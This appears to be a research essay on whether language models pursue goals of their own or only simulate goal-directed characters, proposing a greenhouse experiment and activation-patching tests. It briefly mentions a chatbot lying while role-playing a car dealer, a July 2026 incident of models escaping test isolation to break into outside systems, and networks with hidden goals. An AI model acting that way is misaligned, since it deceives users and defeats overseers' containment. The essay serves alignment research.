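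Shkolnikov found much the same thing after telling models to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". The text at that point was identical in every run, so no run could contain its own secret choice, and the models' later answers were spread over the ten options. When the prompt stated the choice, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. A character's commitments can therefore be stable once they are in the text. Shanahan and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that writes down its chosen object in a hidden monologue.

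Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot as "role-play all the way down". In their view, the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals, and a user who provokes threats from it has not uncovered its true self. But the characters it plays can still adapt. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer with two customers, one who knows a car's mileage but not its age and one who knows its age but not its mileage. To play the part well, it must lie to each customer about what that customer doesn't know. Shkolnikov's finding that concealment depended on what Amy knew is therefore what the role-play view would lead us to expect.

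One reply is that a simulated agent that adapts is an agent for practical purposes. Shanahan and colleagues concede much of this, writing that the distinction between acting for oneself and role-playing it looks "a little moot" once a chatbot can send email or use a bank account. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their intended isolation and broke into outside systems. Shkolnikov sees strong evidence of capability and risk in this incident, but not of malicious agency, because the prompt supplied the objective and the surrounding software kept the models working on it. Someone defending those systems would have faced the same adaptive attack whether or not the models had malicious agency.

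The distinction matters more for predicting behavior under a different prompt, because removing the character should also remove the goal unless the goal belongs to the network.

Reinforcement learning may produce goals of the second kind. Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to models trained without it and say that it may blur the line between simulator and simulacra. Some alignment researchers go further and argue that it turns the model into an agent that uses a simulator. A chess network trained to imitate grandmasters will reproduce their likely mistakes, whereas one trained to win will try to win from every position. Others think reinforcement learning mostly makes one character easier to evoke. If the first group is right, the same aim should appear across many characters, whereas if the second is right, a sufficiently different prompt should displace the usual character along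 with its aim.

### Crossing the goal with the environment

The design proposed below could test these possibilities by keeping the network fixed and varying the character's goal and the environment separately.

A character called Mara looks after a greenhouse with a wheel that turns left or right. She wants the greenhouse warm in half the prompts and cool in the other half. Turning the wheel left heats the greenhouse in one environment and cools it in the other, and turning it right does the opposite. The correct choices are:

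| | Left heats | Left cools |
|---|---|---|
| **Mara wants warmth** | left | right |
| **Mara wants it cool** | right | left |

Let g be +1 if she wants warmth and −1 if she wants it cool, and let e be +1 if left heats and −1 if left cools. The results can then be written as

P(left) = 0.5 + b + αg + βe + γge

Here b is a general preference for turning left. A large α means that Mara tends to turn the wheel in a particular direction for each goal, regardless of what turning it does. A positive β means that she tends to heat the greenhouse whatever her goal, and a negative β means that she tends to cool it. If she always chooses the action that serves her goal, γ is 0.5 and the other terms are zero.

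Suppose Mara chooses correctly 95% of the time when she wants warmth and 75% of the time when she wants it cool. Then γ is 0.35 and β is 0.10. She mostly pursues her assigned goal, but with a bias towards warmth that the assigned goal doesn't explain.

The experimenter would repeat this with different characters, such as a patient botanist and an impatient thief, and give each character both goals. The table shows which conclusions the results would support.

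| Result | Character | Network with its prompt | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions serve the assigned goal in both environments | Behaves as an agent with that goal | Adapts to both changes | Can serve either goal; no sign of its own |
| Actions depend on the goal but not on the wheel | Makes moves associated with its role | Doesn't adapt to the wheel | No evidence of a goal |
| Actions seek one outcome whatever the goal | Doesn't pursue its assigned goal | Adapts, but towards another outcome | May have a goal, if this holds for all characters |
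| Actions serve the goal, with a lean towards one outcome | Pursues its goal imperfectly | Adapts | May have a disposition, if this holds for all characters |
| Actions serve the goal only for some characters | Some characters behave as agents | Adapts under some prompts | Has the ability, but the prompt affects its use |

A bias towards warmth could also come from an association between greenhouses and heat. Experimenters should test settings other than a greenhouse and include prompts that assign no goal. Disconnecting the wheel would add another control, because neither goal would then give a reason to turn it one way rather than the other.

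The columns are harder to separate than they look in the table. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that it is unclear how to distinguish a simple language model agent from the network, the prompt or the environment that the text describes. Mara, her goal and the wheel are all described in one prompt, so changing her goal may also change what sort of person she seems to be. This is another reason to give both goals to several characters.

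Telling the network something that Mara doesn't know would help to distinguish simulating her from seeking her goal. The story could say that a repairman reversed the wheel overnight and that Mara hasn't heard about it. A faithful simulation would have her turn the wheel the old way and get the wrong result. This would not mean that Mara had failed to adapt, because she didn't know about the change. If the network were itself seeking her goal, it would have her turn the wheel the new way. A network that is bad at keeping track of what characters know could also do this, so the experimenter should separately ask it what Mara believes the wheel does.

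*Propensity Inference* (2026) varied some of the necessary factors. It measured how 12 features of a scenario affected the behavior of 23 models, including whether the prompt assigned a goal, whether goals conflicted and how effective an action would be. It drew assigned goals at random from a set of eight. The effects of particular goals were more consistent within model families than between them, but otherwise hard to interpret. The crossed design would need to measure the interaction between the goal and what the action achieves, because their separate effects cannot show that actions serve the goal.

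Some evidence suggests that behaviour can persist after a change of character. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), telling models to act as human participants had little effect on how human-like their choices of goals were, although Gemini 2.5 Pro became less repetitive than people and cycled through its goals more. The behaviour may have persisted because of something in the networks, or because the instruction was too weak to replace the models' usual character.

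*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses a grid world to test whether agents are drawn to something their prompt did not tell them to pursue. The agent can take either of two equally short paths, one of which contains a useless key. The paper conjectures that agents may be drawn to such keys because training has taught them to associate keys with progress in games. Running the same grid with different assigned characters would help show whether the attraction comes from the network or from the character.

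### Causal abstraction and a simulated coin

Testing whether a language model simulates a system requires a definition of "simulate". *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) proposes one based on causal abstraction, a relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one. Under this definition, a language model simulates a system for an observer if the observer's causal model of that system is an abstraction of the language model.

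In the example, the observer thinks of a coin as starting in either a heads-causing or a tails-causing state, with equal probability. The starting state determines how it lands. To simulate the coin, the observer sends one of three prompts, such as "flip a coin", and interprets the output "Heads" as the coin landing heads and "Tails" as tails. Write τ for this interpretation, M_O(Pr_O) for the outcomes the observer expects and M_L(Pr_L) for the language model's outputs. The simulation succeeds if

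M_O(Pr_O) = τ(M_L(Pr_L))

A language model that outputs "Heads" half the time and "Tails" the other half meets this condition. If it gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and the software always selects the most likely word, it fails, because every toss lands heads. It also fails if it answers "H" or "T" and the observer doesn't interpret those letters as heads or tails. An observer who does would count the same outputs as a success, so whether a system is a simulation depends partly on the observer.

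Simmons leaves interventions out of the worked example, but they matter most for adaptation. If someone places the coin in the heads-causing state, it should always land heads. The three prompts don't mention the starting state, so the language model would still answer "Tails" half the time, which matches the coin's usual frequencies but not the effect of the intervention.

The same weakness would affect a simulation of Mara. She should turn the wheel left in two of the four conditions, so a network that always chose at random would match her overall frequency. A stricter criterion would require a match under every intervention i that the observer cares about:

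P_O(action | i) = P_L(τ(output) = action | prompt describing i)

Here P_O is the observer's expectations about Mara, and P_L is the network's output probabilities. For the greenhouse, this means four comparisons. Simmons states the general proposal as a hypothesis and leaves the arguments for it to later work.

### Predicting an adaptive character

The stricter criterion leads to a difficult objection to any contrast between simulation and adaptation. A good enough predictor of an adaptive character must itself produce adaptive behaviour. Suppose Mara turns left in one condition and right in another, and the network gives her correct action a probability of at least 1 − ε in both. The probability of turning left must then differ between the conditions by at least

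(1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε

If ε is 0.05, the difference is at least 0.90. The network's output changes in the right direction when the wheel changes, even if we call that output a prediction of Mara.

The objection holds for the network with its prompt, as long as the predictions stay accurate when the environment changes. High average accuracy is not enough, because if one scene in a thousand had a reversed wheel, a predictor that ignored every reversal would lose at most 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy. Predicting someone else's record is not enough either, since Centaur did that well but adapted only weakly when it played on its own.

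The objection doesn't show that the network shares Mara's goal. The same network may predict her equally well when she wants the opposite, and it should predict her mistakes too. The objection also doesn't apply to characters who fail to adapt, because an excellent predictor of a stubborn gardener would keep turning the wheel the wrong way.

Behaviour can separate some versions of the two views, but not all. A network that plays Mara and one that shares her goal will act identically whenever her knowledge and the network's lead to the same action. Their actions differ when she has false beliefs, when another character takes over or when the prompt assigns no goal. Even if an aim appears under every character, the network could be simulating an AI with a hidden goal. That explanation predicts the same behaviour as the network having the goal itself, so more prompts of the same kind would not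 distinguish the two explanations.

### Looking inside the network

Internal evidence could show which part of the network's computation Mara's choice depends on, which a behavioural score alone can't. An experimenter could record the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it reads the prompt) when Mara wants warmth and copy them into a run where she wants the greenhouse cool. If the copied activations represent her goal, her choice should change from right to left when left heats the greenhouse, and from left to right when left cools it. If they only make the word "left" more likely, she should turn left in both environments.

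Shkolnikov cites earlier work that recovered latent knowledge from activations and changed models' behaviour by altering representations related to truth, so such experiments are feasible in principle. The story about the repairman allows a stricter test, because the network might represent both what the wheel really does and what Mara thinks it does. If altering only the representation of her belief changes her action, the network is using a model of her as a separate character. If altering the representation of the wheel's true state changes her action while her belief stays the same, the network is using information that she doesn't have.

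The experimenter would look for a goal of the network's own by searching for a representation of an outcome that influences actions across many characters, including those assigned the opposite goal. Removing this representation should weaken the unassigned tendency without damaging the network's ability to work out what the wheel does. This would be much stronger evidence of such a goal than behaviour alone, although Shkolnikov could still trace the goal to training. The goal would also matter for safety, because rewriting the prompt might not remove it.
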